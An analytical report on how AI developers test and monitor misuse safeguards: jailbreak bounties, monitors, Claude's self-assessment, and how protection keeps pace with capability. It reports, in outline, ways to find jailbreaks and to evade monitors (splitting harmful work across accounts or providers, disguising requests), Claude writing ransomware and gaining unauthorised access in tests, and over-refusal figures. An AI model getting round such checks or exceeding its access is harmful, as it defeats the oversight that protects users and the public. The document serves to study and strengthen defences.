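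The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a similar arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI says AISI began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, in May 2025, and that the testing is ongoing rather than tied to one launch. Across developers, AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose that attempts to get past a safeguard are independent and that each has the same chance p of success. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If p were higher than 3/n, all n attempts would fail less than 5% of the time. So when n attempts all fail, statisticians say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n.

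No technique in the January test got answers to all eight questions in 198,000 attempts, so the upper bound on the success rate is 3/198,000, or about 1.5 in 100,000. There was one success for high-risk vulnerabilities, which raises the bound for those to about 2.4 in 100,000. Gray Swan's attacker failed on all 100 plainly harmful questions, but with so few questions, the success rate there is only known to be below 3%.

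Even if the assumptions held, a rate of 1.5 in 100,000 would not be negligible. Attackers may need only one success, and a million attempts at that rate would produce 15.

But the attempts were not independent. The January testers averaged 114 attempts an hour, or one every 30 seconds or so, so most attempts must have been automated or small changes to earlier ones. If 200 people had each spent the whole test varying one idea, the number of independent attempts would be closer to 200 than to 198,000, and the bound would be 1.5% instead of 0.0015%.

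Hours may be a more natural unit, since people find jailbreaks by spending time looking for them. By the same reasoning, no success in 1,736 hours implies a rate below one universal jailbreak per 580 hours of similar work.

Attackers also learn from their failures, which the bound doesn't account for. Suppose a jailbreak requires three tricks, and an attacker has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing each. Someone who must guess all three at once has a one in a billion chance per try, so a test of 198,000 tries would almost certainly find nothing. But someone who can tell when one trick has worked can look for them one at a time, and needs only about 3,000 tries on average. Anthropic helped government testers work this way by giving them versions of its models with different levels of protection, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences.

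Attackers without such help can sometimes create their own feedback. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method, gradually improves an attack using only the system's responses. AISI developed it in February 2026, a month after Anthropic published its study, so no count of failed attempts from January could have included it. CNAS credits the method with once again making jailbreaks easier to find, but it doesn't always succeed. Trajectory Labs spent roughly five days applying it to Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards and got some answers to single questions but found no universal jailbreak.

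Sharing jailbreaks raises the success rate even more abruptly, though a copied jailbreak may still need some work. Anthropic reported that in its 2025 contest, people who had already got the model to answer seven of the eight questions needed at least three more hours for the last one, a short delay for someone who plans to spend months on a weapon.

The third classifier design shows how misleading the bound can be. It had no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, so its bound was about 0.5 in 100,000, a third of the newest design's. Experts outside the bounty still broke the design. The bound didn't cover them because it applied only to people with the same skills, tools and persistence as the bounty's participants.

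A clean result rules out easy jailbreaks, because in 1,700 hours testers would almost certainly have found any technique that an ordinary bounty participant could find in an afternoon. Protection against casual misuse is worth having, particularly since AISI has broken other safeguards in ten minutes. But a clean result cannot show that no universal jailbreak exists, or that a better team would need much longer than six hours to find one.

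### Measures to track over time

A developer can check whether its safeguards are getting weaker by repeating a test and comparing the results. The four measures below cover different parts of that question.

| Measure | What it shows | What can distort it | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to first jailbreak | How much skilled work an attacker needs | Better testers or methods, and luck | Skill, tools, tasks, and whether hours are per person or in total |
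| Breadth | How much an attacker can do with one technique | A short or unrepresentative list of tasks | The difficulty and range of tasks, and the pass mark |
| Repair time | How long a weakness stays useful after the developer learns of it | A narrow patch that counts as a full repair | When the clock starts and stops |
| Repeat tests after repair | Whether the repair also stops variations on the attack | Trying only the original technique | Testers' skill and time limit |

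Hours to first jailbreak is the easiest figure to understand, but it varies a lot by chance. If a team has the same chance of success in every hour and needs 50 hours on average, it will succeed within six hours about 11% of the time and need more than 100 hours about 14% of the time. Two tests of identical safeguards could give very different results. Averaging the results of several teams working separately would give a steadier figure. A team that finds no jailbreak in 74 hours should report "more than 74 hours", because leaving out its result would make the average too low.

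The figure also means little without knowing the range of requests the attack worked on. AISI's times on Fable 5 (a few hours) and GPT-5.5 (six hours) look similar, but the GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every request OpenAI supplied, including long tasks. A developer could track the hours needed to reach fixed levels, such as one answer, answers to most of a set of requests, and a complete long task. It could then see whether attackers were reaching the later levels sooner, even if the time to the first answer stayed the same.

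Repair time measures the developer's response more than the strength of its safeguards. A company could block the exact prompts in a report within an hour and leave close variations working. OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.5 may have been quick and effective, but nobody outside the company could tell without AISI's check. Repair time should be counted until the safeguards pass a repeat test that includes new variations.

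Repeat tests give the most direct evidence of whether safeguards still work, provided the comparison is fair. Trajectory Labs attacked the safeguards of both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but the results are hard to compare because Anthropic changed its policy between the two. Anthropic handled a similar problem better in tests with its automated attacker. It had removed two tasks, added seven and upgraded the system that checks for cheating, so it ran the new version on older models too. Fable 5.1 was about as hard to break as Fable 5. If Anthropic had compared Fable 5.1's new score with Fable 5's old one, a change in the test could have looked like a change in the safeguards.

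## What monitoring of real use can and cannot reveal

Live monitoring is the analysis of real use of a released model to find misuse, including misuse that the safeguards failed to block. Developers use it to learn what customers have got out of the model, whereas attack tests show what skilled testers can get out of it. Live monitoring covers attackers who would never join a bounty or publish a jailbreak, but the developer has to recognise their conversations among millions of harmless ones.

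### From a flag to a repair

Suppose someone splits a ransomware project into a dozen innocent-looking requests, and the blocking classifier lets them all through. Later, an automatic monitor scans the whole conversation and flags it. The monitor can outperform the blocking classifier because no user is waiting, so it can take longer and use more computing power, as Anthropic pointed out in 2025. Software then ranks the flagged conversations by urgency, and human reviewers start with the most urgent. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older account, also describes thresholds that trigger automatic action, while staff decide borderline cases and audit the classifiers.

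If a reviewer confirms the misuse, the developer can restrict or ban the account. It can also use the request, which the classifier should have blocked, to retrain the classifier. Anthropic says it may also respond to flagged outputs by changing how it rewards the model in training or by adjusting the standing instructions it gives a released model.

The monitor covers conversations whether or not a safeguard stopped them, so it gives a rough measure of how much misuse the safeguards miss. Suppose reviewers confirm 80 harmful conversations in a month. The model refused 50, classifiers blocked 20, and the other 10 ended with a harmful answer. The safeguards therefore missed 12.5% of the misuse that the monitor found. If that share rises from month to month, the safeguards may be failing or attackers may be improving. The true share is probably higher, because a disguise that gets past the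 blocking classifier will often get past the monitor too.

### Claude's ratings of its own conversations

Since June 2026, Anthropic has used a new kind of monitor in which Claude assesses the safety of its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system asks for this assessment by adding a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude states whether the conversation includes a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review the conversation and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence explanation.

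The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *难怪Claude突然封号* (2026), describes an example that Anthropic published. A user who claimed to be running a security exercise asked Claude for a script to encrypt a folder, and Claude wrote it. The user then asked for a version that deleted the original files, left a ransom note and spread to other computers on the network, and Claude wrote that too. But in its hidden assessment, Claude labelled the conversation as ransomware, recorded that it had not refused and gave it the highest priority score, ten. In another conversation, Claude refused and gave a score of five. The user never sees these assessments, and they aren't added to the later conversation.

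The method needs little extra computing because it reuses intermediate results the model stored while processing the conversation. A separate classifier has to read the whole conversation again, along with a long set of rules. A second account, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), puts the extra computing at less than 2%, compared with almost a quarter for some separate classifiers.

Anthropic trained Claude to do this in two stages. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. Anthropic trained Claude only on the assessments, so that it would not learn to imitate the harmful conversations they described. In the second stage, Claude practised and was scored on skills including spotting violations, choosing the right category and giving a priority close to Mythos Preview's.

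On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. In a comparison of four model sizes at the same false positive rate, 凤凰网 reports, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. The 96% can be compared with Fable 5's 78% only if both tests used the same conversations. When Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, Claude still caught nearly as much of the omitted type of misuse. For fraud, it caught between 80% and just over 90%. This matters for live monitoring because attackers will think of misuse that nobody included in the training data.

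According to Zhang and colleagues, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. 凤凰网 reports that it found a single API customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and that Anthropic sent evidence to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, the method led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. If one customer could commit 100,000 violations without triggering the other monitors, a low count from those monitors was weak evidence that misuse was rare.

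Self-assessment works less well for blocking requests in real time. When Anthropic tried this, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could see which wording triggered a block and try something else. Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment silently, groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in one day to its safety team. Attackers can still infer from a ban that something gave them away, but the ban comes later and doesn't show which requests led to it.

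### Why 78% agreement is not a 22% miss rate

Anthropic can't calculate a true miss rate because it knows only which conversations the stronger classifier flagged, not which were really harmful. Suppose there were 100 harmful conversations and the stronger classifier caught 80. Self-assessment would catch about 62 of those. If it also caught four of the 20 that the stronger classifier missed, it would catch 66 in total, for a true miss rate of 34%.

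Errors in the other direction can make self-assessment look worse than it is. If the stronger classifier wrongly flags a chemistry student's homework and Claude does not, the comparison counts this as a miss, even though Claude was right. Some of Claude's "false positives" may also be real misuse that the stronger classifier failed to recognise.

Claude's training makes its agreement with the stronger classifier harder to interpret. Claude learned from Mythos Preview how to assess conversations, so it may have learned that model's mistakes. If the stronger classifier makes the same mistakes, the two will agree even where both are wrong.

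In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, the software developer O’Shei (2026) raises a different objection, that self-assessment relies on the model an attacker has just fooled to judge the attack. A separate classifier may understand the conversation less well, but the jailbreak that persuaded Claude to help has not already worked on it. The ransomware example shows that Claude can recognise what it has done after helping, but not how often it recognises it.

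The 78% figure can't settle this because it combines refused and answered requests. Suppose Claude refused 90 of 100 harmful requests and answered ten. If it flagged 84% of those it refused but only 24% of those it answered, the overall rate would still be 78%. Anthropic could address O'Shei's objection by publishing the rate for answered requests alone.

### Finding 100 harmful conversations in a million

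Even a good monitor produces mostly false flags when misuse is rare. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are harmful and that Fable 5's figures are true rates, so the monitor flags 78% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones. It would flag 78 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. Reading every flagged conversation, at five minutes each, would take about 840 hours.

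The 22 missed conversations would be among about 990,000 that the monitor did not flag. Someone reading those at random would find about one harmful conversation in every 45,000, so developers can't easily measure the true miss rate by having people check a sample. They could improve their chances of finding missed conversations by reading more of those that the monitor almost flagged, but this would not help with misuse that looked entirely harmless.

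Grouping flags by account makes reviewing them manageable. Suppose the million conversations came from 100,000 accounts with ten each, and reviewers look only at accounts with three or more flags. If false flags fall at random, only about 11 harmless accounts will have that many. If all 100 harmful conversations came from ten accounts, reviewers would almost certainly see all ten. They would have about 21 accounts to examine instead of 10,000 conversations.

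Some users get more false flags than others. A security researcher or a crime novelist may get several every day. Anthropic can reduce these flags by adding a note to the assessment instruction saying, for example, that a customer has permission to look for flaws in a particular piece of software. Claude then doesn't flag work on that software but still flags attacks on anything else.

Grouping also fails if the attacker spreads the conversations across more accounts. If the 100 harmful conversations came from 100 accounts, each of which also had nine harmless conversations, the three-flag rule would be expected to catch fewer than one of those accounts. Someone planning a serious attack may need only one conversation, so urgent cases need a separate route to a reviewer.

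OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for its own AI agents that reduces the number of flags in stages. It starts with probes, followed by a language model that reviews activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. The same approach could work for detecting customer misuse. If a second stage removed 99% of the false flags in the example and kept 90% of the true ones, reviewers would have about 170 conversations to read, 70 of them harmful. The system would also miss eight more harmful conversations.

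After discovering that its biology classifiers had not covered its contractors' chats, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human turn from the affected period. The Next Web reports that Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or about one for every 111,000 exchanges. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations were potentially dual-use.

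Even if each conversation had contained ten exchanges, a false positive rate of 1% would have produced about 133,000 flags. A search that flags only 62 transcripts is easier to review, but it may miss more. The review is good evidence that those 62 were mostly harmless, but weaker evidence about the millions of transcripts that nobody read, because a biology question that a contractor disguised well enough to fool Sonnet 5 would not have been flagged.

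### Estimating the misuse that nobody found

A developer can estimate how much misuse it has missed by running two monitors and checking how many cases both find. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then check how many fish in the next catch have marks.

Suppose reviewers confirm 80 harmful conversations found by monitor A and 60 found by monitor B, and 48 of them are the same. Monitor A found 48 of B's 60 cases, or 80%. If B's cases are typical of all misuse, A should also have found about 80% of the total. Since A found 80 cases, the total is about 100:

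80 × 60 / 48 = 100

Together the monitors found 92 different cases (80 + 60 − 48), so they probably missed about eight. Chance could easily move that estimate by about eight in either direction.

The calculation assumes that the monitors are independent, meaning that B is no more likely to catch a case because A caught it. Let N be the true number of harmful conversations, a and b the shares that each monitor finds, and c the share that both find. On average, the method gives

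(Na × Nb) / (Nc) = N × ab/c

If the monitors are independent, c equals ab and the estimated total is N, the true total. If both tend to catch obvious cases and miss disguised ones, c is larger than ab and the estimate is too low. For example, if the true total is 150, independent monitors that found 80 and 60 cases would have 32 in common on average, but two monitors with similar strengths could easily have 48 in common. The developer would then estimate a total of 100 and conclude that the monitors had missed eight cases when they had missed 58.

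The most serious gap is misuse that neither monitor can detect. If another 1,000 harmful conversations looked like ordinary research, both monitors would miss all of them and the estimate would still be 100. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers try to disguise dangerous biology in this way.

Self-assessment and a classifier built on another Claude model are a poor pair for this purpose because they are likely to make similar mistakes. A better pair might be one monitor that reads conversations and another that looks only at payments, logins and patterns of use. Reports from victims or security companies could be a third source. But if two monitors mainly catch different kinds of misuse, they will share fewer cases than chance would produce, and the estimate will be too high. Reviewers also have to remove false flags first, because otherwise each monitor's mistakes would look like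 cases the other had missed.

### Planted test cases

Developers can also plant harmful-looking conversations and see whether the monitor finds them. Because they know the right answer for each one, they can calculate a true catch rate for the kind of misuse they planted. They can also time how long a case takes to reach a reviewer and check whether the reviewer decides correctly.

A regular supply of planted cases would quickly show whether a monitor had stopped working. A working monitor that normally catches 80% of them has only about a one in 3,000 chance of missing five in a row. The cases have to come through every route that customers and contractors use. One sent through Anthropic's contractor platforms could have revealed the missing biology classifiers months earlier.

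Bug bounties can provide more realistic tests. In 2025 Anthropic said it would run its monitors on bounty traffic to measure how well they identify people who get past the safeguards. The jailbreaks are real, and the company knows who is attempting them. But nobody will ban participants for succeeding, so they have no reason to hide, and the monitors may catch a larger share of them than of criminals.

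Known incidents can serve the same purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of its own test records for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. An early scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but left out a group of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then ran a simple scan for signs of internet access on about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan selected. This search found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

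Finding all four is encouraging, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The missed incident also shows that even an accurate monitor can't catch incidents in records it never receives. These incidents were accidents in tests, but a search for customer misuse can leave out records in the same way.

Planted cases test a monitor only on the kinds of misuse that somebody thought to plant. A monitor that catches all of them can still miss real misuse that an attacker has disguised in a new way.

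### Conversations the developer can't see

The share of traffic that a developer monitors matters as much as the monitor's accuracy. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools. OpenAI described this coverage in November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which lists monitoring as one of several protections, alongside training, isolated test environments and blocking. Anthropic's 78% instead measures how well a monitor works on the conversations it reads. A monitor that catches 78% of misuse but covers only 80% of conversations catches about 62% overall, if misuse is equally common in the unmonitored conversations. It may well be more common there, because attackers have a reason to avoid monitoring.

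Some businesses pay for arrangements under which the developer does not keep their data, often because their work is confidential. The developer can still block individual requests as they arrive, but it can't look back through them for a pattern. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system for these customers, which entered public testing in November. It looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage. This could help a bank discover that an employee or a thief with a stolen login is misusing its account. It would probably help less if the customer itself were the attacker and controlled the records.

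Customers who use a model through another company's cloud may have to do more of the monitoring themselves. Anthropic advises customers using Claude through Amazon Bedrock to store prompts and answers for their own evaluation. For stronger protection, it suggests that they set up human review and restrict users who often break the rules, which a small company may never do.

An attacker can also split a project between providers, for example by using one company's model to find a software flaw and another's to write the email that delivers the attack. Each developer would see only work that could be legitimate. To see the whole project, developers would have to share information and be able to tell that two accounts belonged to the same person. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes coordination across many organisations as necessary for combating online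 predators, and it is probably also necessary for combating criminals who move between AI services.

Developers also can't monitor the use of open-weight models, which a banned attacker may turn to next. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model gave answers that broke the test's rules for 44% of 1,849 cyber misuse prompts. Every closed frontier model tested stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. If detected misuse falls on one platform, attackers may have given up, moved elsewhere or learned to avoid detection, and the developer can't tell which from its logs.

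The logs also don't show what happened after the conversation. A developer may know that someone received a phishing email template, but not whether they sent it or anyone lost money. Stein and Dunlop (2024) explain in *Safe beyond sale* that this information is divided among cloud companies, businesses that build applications on the models, their users and the people affected. They point out that the UK's statistics office already receives anonymised payment data from card companies. A similar arrangement for AI could show broad patterns of use, but finding a particular attacker would require much more detailed information.

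### How much monitoring people will accept

Better monitoring usually requires the developer to read more private conversations. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's chats with AI would limit political freedom, especially as politics becomes more authoritarian. They compare extreme versions with the heavily criticised proposal to scan WhatsApp messages on users' phones. The alternatives they mention include privacy-preserving ways to share usage data, and monitoring only businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. The second option would protect ordinary users' privacy but miss an individual planning an attack from a personal account.

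When Anthropic described self-assessment in October, some users objected strongly. One commenter quoted by 凤凰网 said users should decide for themselves what is ethical. Such objections are harder to dismiss when monitoring is silent, because people can't challenge a score they never see. But if Anthropic showed users their scores, attackers could use the scores to test different wordings, as they did when Anthropic tried self-assessment as a live block.

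Users can be reported to the police as well as lose their accounts. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, describes two cases in which Anthropic reported violent threats, and criticises the company for publishing no threshold for doing so. In one case, in August, a man told Claude on a Friday afternoon that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company notified the police the following Tuesday morning. The man later said he had been joking, and by early September the police had neither arrested nor charged him. The case shows that intent is hard to judge from a conversation and that several days can pass before anyone outside the company hears of a threat.

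A developer could publish its general rules for human review, bans and police reports without revealing what triggers a flag. It could also publish how many accounts it banned and how many appeals succeeded. The number of successful appeals would give the public some idea of how often false flags harm people, though people who expect to lose may never appeal.

### Misuse cases that developers publish

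Developers publish threat reports that describe some of the misuse they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance, scams, and biological and conventional weapons work. Only one case involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, and it was illicit distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another.

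This could mean that Fable 5's safeguards work well. But Fable 5 was available for less than three of those nine months, and Anthropic at first gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. People misusing the stronger models may also have hidden it better. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, so their number doesn't show how common misuse is or whether it is increasing. To compare models, readers would need to know the number of confirmed cases per million conversations for each one, how much of the traffic Anthropic monitored, and how well it did so.

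Threat reports are better evidence of what attackers can do. In late 2025 Anthropic disrupted a campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, with the model doing most of the work. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that criminal groups and hacktivists were running similar campaigns. Other developers can turn such cases into tests for their own safeguards and monitors. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, and others may learn more from incident reports required by law.

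Developers still lack agreed ways to judge a monitor. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which CAISI prepared and published in March as NIST AI 800-4, draws on a review of 87 papers and consultations with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US agencies. It describes best practices, validated methods and even common terms as still at an early stage. Unsolved problems include how to detect gradual changes in a system's behaviour, keep logs when a service runs on many connected systems, and share information about incidents. The experts also disagreed or were unsure about how often to monitor and how much automated monitoring people should check. Without answers, a developer can report that its monitor agrees with another classifier 78% of the time, but nobody can say whether that is good enough.

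Outsiders have also had little opportunity to test these systems. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* argues that companies' monitors need much more thorough study, but notes that researchers lack access to them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. Assessors with that access could plant test cases without telling the monitoring team and read a random sample of the conversations that no monitor flagged.

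## Whether safeguards keep up as models become more capable

Even a developer that knew its true miss rate could not tell from that figure alone how much harm to expect. Roughly,

expected harm = harmful attempts × miss rate × average harm per miss

If a new model makes each successful bypass ten times as harmful, the share of harmful requests that get through must fall to a tenth of what it was for expected harm to stay the same. A developer that blocked 99% of harmful requests to the old model must therefore block 99.9% of those to the new one. If it still blocks 99%, its published figure will not change, even though expected harm will have grown tenfold.

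If each miss keeps getting more harmful, safeguards will soon need very low miss rates. If harm per miss doubled every six months, a developer that could tolerate a miss rate of 2% today would need about 0.03% in three years. Under the 3/n rule, 150 independent attacks that all fail can show the rate is probably below 2%, but showing it is probably below 0.03% takes about 10,000. The six-month doubling time is hypothetical. AISI reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone was doubling every few months, though longer tasks don't translate directly into more harm.

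A developer can also reduce the harm done each time safeguards miss misuse. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes giving users only a finished result, such as a patch for a flaw, instead of a model they can steer. Someone who misuses that product gets much less from it. The harm from each miss also falls as other tools become as capable. The Decoder reports that on 70 cyber tasks, leading open-weight models matched closed models from four to five months earlier. A bypass therefore adds most to attackers' abilities in the first months after release, when the developer has had the least time to find weaknesses.

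### How suddenly abilities can change

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest range the institute has built, which imitates a company network with stronger security than its earlier ranges. AISI planted no route into it, so the models had to find their own. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth.

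AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards off. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra extra access. The results therefore indicate what an attacker might do after getting past every safeguard. They are not evidence of how hard the safeguards are to get past, or of how Astra would do against a company whose staff respond to alerts.

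Even a complete bypass of GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards would not have let an attacker succeed on Zero Energy, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which suggests a true success rate of at least 78%. For this kind of attack, there is therefore no ratio between the two models' success rates that OpenAI could use to scale down the miss rate it tolerated before, and it would have to work out a tolerable rate from scratch.

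Earlier scores gave little indication of how soon a model would defeat a better-protected network. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on AISI's previous corporate range, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. That result could have meant that the model was already close to defeating such a network, or that doing so would take several more versions.

Other abilities changed much less between the same two models. The security firm Irregular tested both for OpenAI, and its results appear below with some of OpenAI's own.

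| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy: break into a simulated company network | 0 | 11 of 11 completed runs | None |
| Sandbox Bench: exploit software similar to some that OpenAI uses internally | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 | 10 |
| FrontierCyber: find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 | 2.5 |
| Irregular's short evasion challenges | 51% | 52% | 1.0 |

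Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The lack of improvement in evasion matters because Zero Energy had no defenders to evade. Astra's advantage over its predecessor may be much smaller against a well-guarded company than AISI's result suggests. A single safeguard target for all cyber misuse would be too strict for some tasks and far too loose for others.

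How fast a model works matters as well as whether it succeeds. Thesis9 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. If a monitor groups its flags once a night, as Anthropic's self-assessment system does, an attack that starts in the morning could be over before anyone sees the flags.

### What makes safeguards harder to defeat

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get past the older system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Getting past the newer system's safeguards took over seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. The effort rose about 40-fold, but the number of successful bypasses won't necessarily fall by the same factor, because one person can do the seven hours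 of work and share the result.

A model's capability explains little of how well it resists attacks. AISI compared models' resistance in a public competition with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and found that the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies describes a slight upward trend, and attributes the large gains in resistance to companies' deliberate spending on classifiers and training. His team took about 30 minutes to jailbreak some recent models and about five hours to jailbreak others from different companies.

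OpenAI's newer figures also suggest that resistance to jailbreaks comes from training. GPT-6 Luna, a small, cheap model, scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all of OpenAI's main tests of biological ability. Yet OpenAI reports that Luna refused 73.8% of jailbreak prompts about high-risk biology, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8%. The comparison is unfair to GPT-5.6 Sol because AI attackers wrote the prompts to break earlier models, and OpenAI says Luna may refuse too much. But such a large gap in favour of the less able model is hard to explain if ability makes models resistant. GPT-5.5, which is older than GPT-5.6 Sol, also did slightly better than it, refusing 11.5%.

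How well safeguards keep up also depends on the subject, partly because developers choose where to put their resources. A classifier built for biology does not stop fraud. AISI adds that a subject with few legitimate uses is easier to protect, since blocking it does little harm to honest users. Cybersecurity is harder to protect because defenders and attackers ask for much the same help. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the share of jailbreak prompts that succeeded fell from 94% to 3% for high-risk biology, but only from 41% to 8.5% for cyber. A fivefold improvement would not offset a tenfold rise in ability like the one on Sandbox Bench, so OpenAI's other safeguards would have to make up the difference. OpenAI says that in offline tests its reasoning monitor, the language model that makes the final decision to block, performed about as well as it had for GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since added probes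 that pass more suspicious content to this monitor, but it has not published a figure for how much the whole system improved against attackers.

Outside testing found a smaller improvement in biology. The nonprofit SecureBio measured how often the models, with safeguards on, answered requests they should have refused. That share fell from about 34% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 17% for Astra, while the share of harmless requests refused rose from 1% to nearly 5%. Some of the answers SecureBio counted were probably low-risk. Even so, its results show a twofold improvement, compared with about 35-fold in the other test, for roughly the same change. Someone choosing a required miss rate would need to know which result is closer to what real attackers experience.

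AISI's more recent jailbreaks also don't clearly show whether safeguards are getting stronger. Jailbreaking GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 took hours, much like the earlier seven-hour biology jailbreak, but the newer jailbreaks concerned cyberattacks, and AISI's methods had improved in the meantime. Testers can separate the effect of better safeguards from that of better attacks by trying both old and new attack methods on both old and new safeguards. The hours below are invented.

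| | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Old attack methods | 10 hours | 40 hours |
| New attack methods | 2 hours | 8 hours |

In this example, the safeguards have become four times as hard to defeat, but attackers have become five times as fast, so the time needed to defeat the safeguards has fallen from 10 hours to 8. Users are slightly less protected than before, even though the developer has greatly improved the safeguards. Someone who tested each system only with the methods available at the time would see only the drop in hours and might conclude that the developer had achieved nothing.

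### When developers loosen safeguards

Developers also change safeguards to stop them blocking harmless requests. When Anthropic cut how often Fable 5's biology questions fell back to Opus 5 by about 85% in August 2026, it rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate blocked from allowed content. Fable 5 now answers most questions about symptoms, lab results and basic biology, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

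Anthropic published no miss rate from before or after the change. It says the new classifier still generally fires on harmful requests, which could mean 95% of the time or 99.9%. The difference matters for a model that, in Anthropic's assessment, could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon.

The 85% figure can't fill this gap. If the old classifier caused 10,000 fallbacks, 20 of them for harmful requests, the new one would cause 1,500, which could include all 20 harmful requests or only five. Anthropic has also described the figure in two ways. In August, Anthropic described it as a cut in all biology-related fallbacks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes it as a cut in how often the safeguards fire on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine. The two would be almost the same if nearly all the old fallbacks were for harmless requests, but only the later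 description is about false positives.

The update also reduced the safety margin, which Anthropic had made larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The new classifier could therefore block openly harmful requests as often as before but miss disguised ones more often. Anthropic says the classifier has become better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, which may make up for the smaller margin.

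To show that protection was unchanged, Anthropic could run the old and new versions on the same harmful requests, plain and disguised, and count those that only the old version blocked. If there were none among 3,000 independent requests, such cases would probably make up less than 0.1% of similar requests. A fixed set of prompts isn't tailored to the new version's boundary, so red teams of equal skill could then attack each version and adapt as they go.

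Experts could also read real requests that the new classifier allows and the old one would have blocked. The example has 8,500 of these. If seven were harmful, a random sample of 3,000 would miss all seven about 5% of the time. So even if experts read 3,000 requests and found none harmful, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that the new classifier allows six of the 20 harmful requests the old one blocked.

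The change to Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards is even harder to interpret, because Anthropic changed the policy along with the classifier. The company reports 60% fewer false positives, partly because the model is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits. If 50 of every 100 requests that the old safeguards wrongly blocked were for vulnerability discovery, the policy change would account for 50 of the 60 no longer blocked, and a better classifier for only ten. If only ten were for discovery, a better classifier would account for 50.

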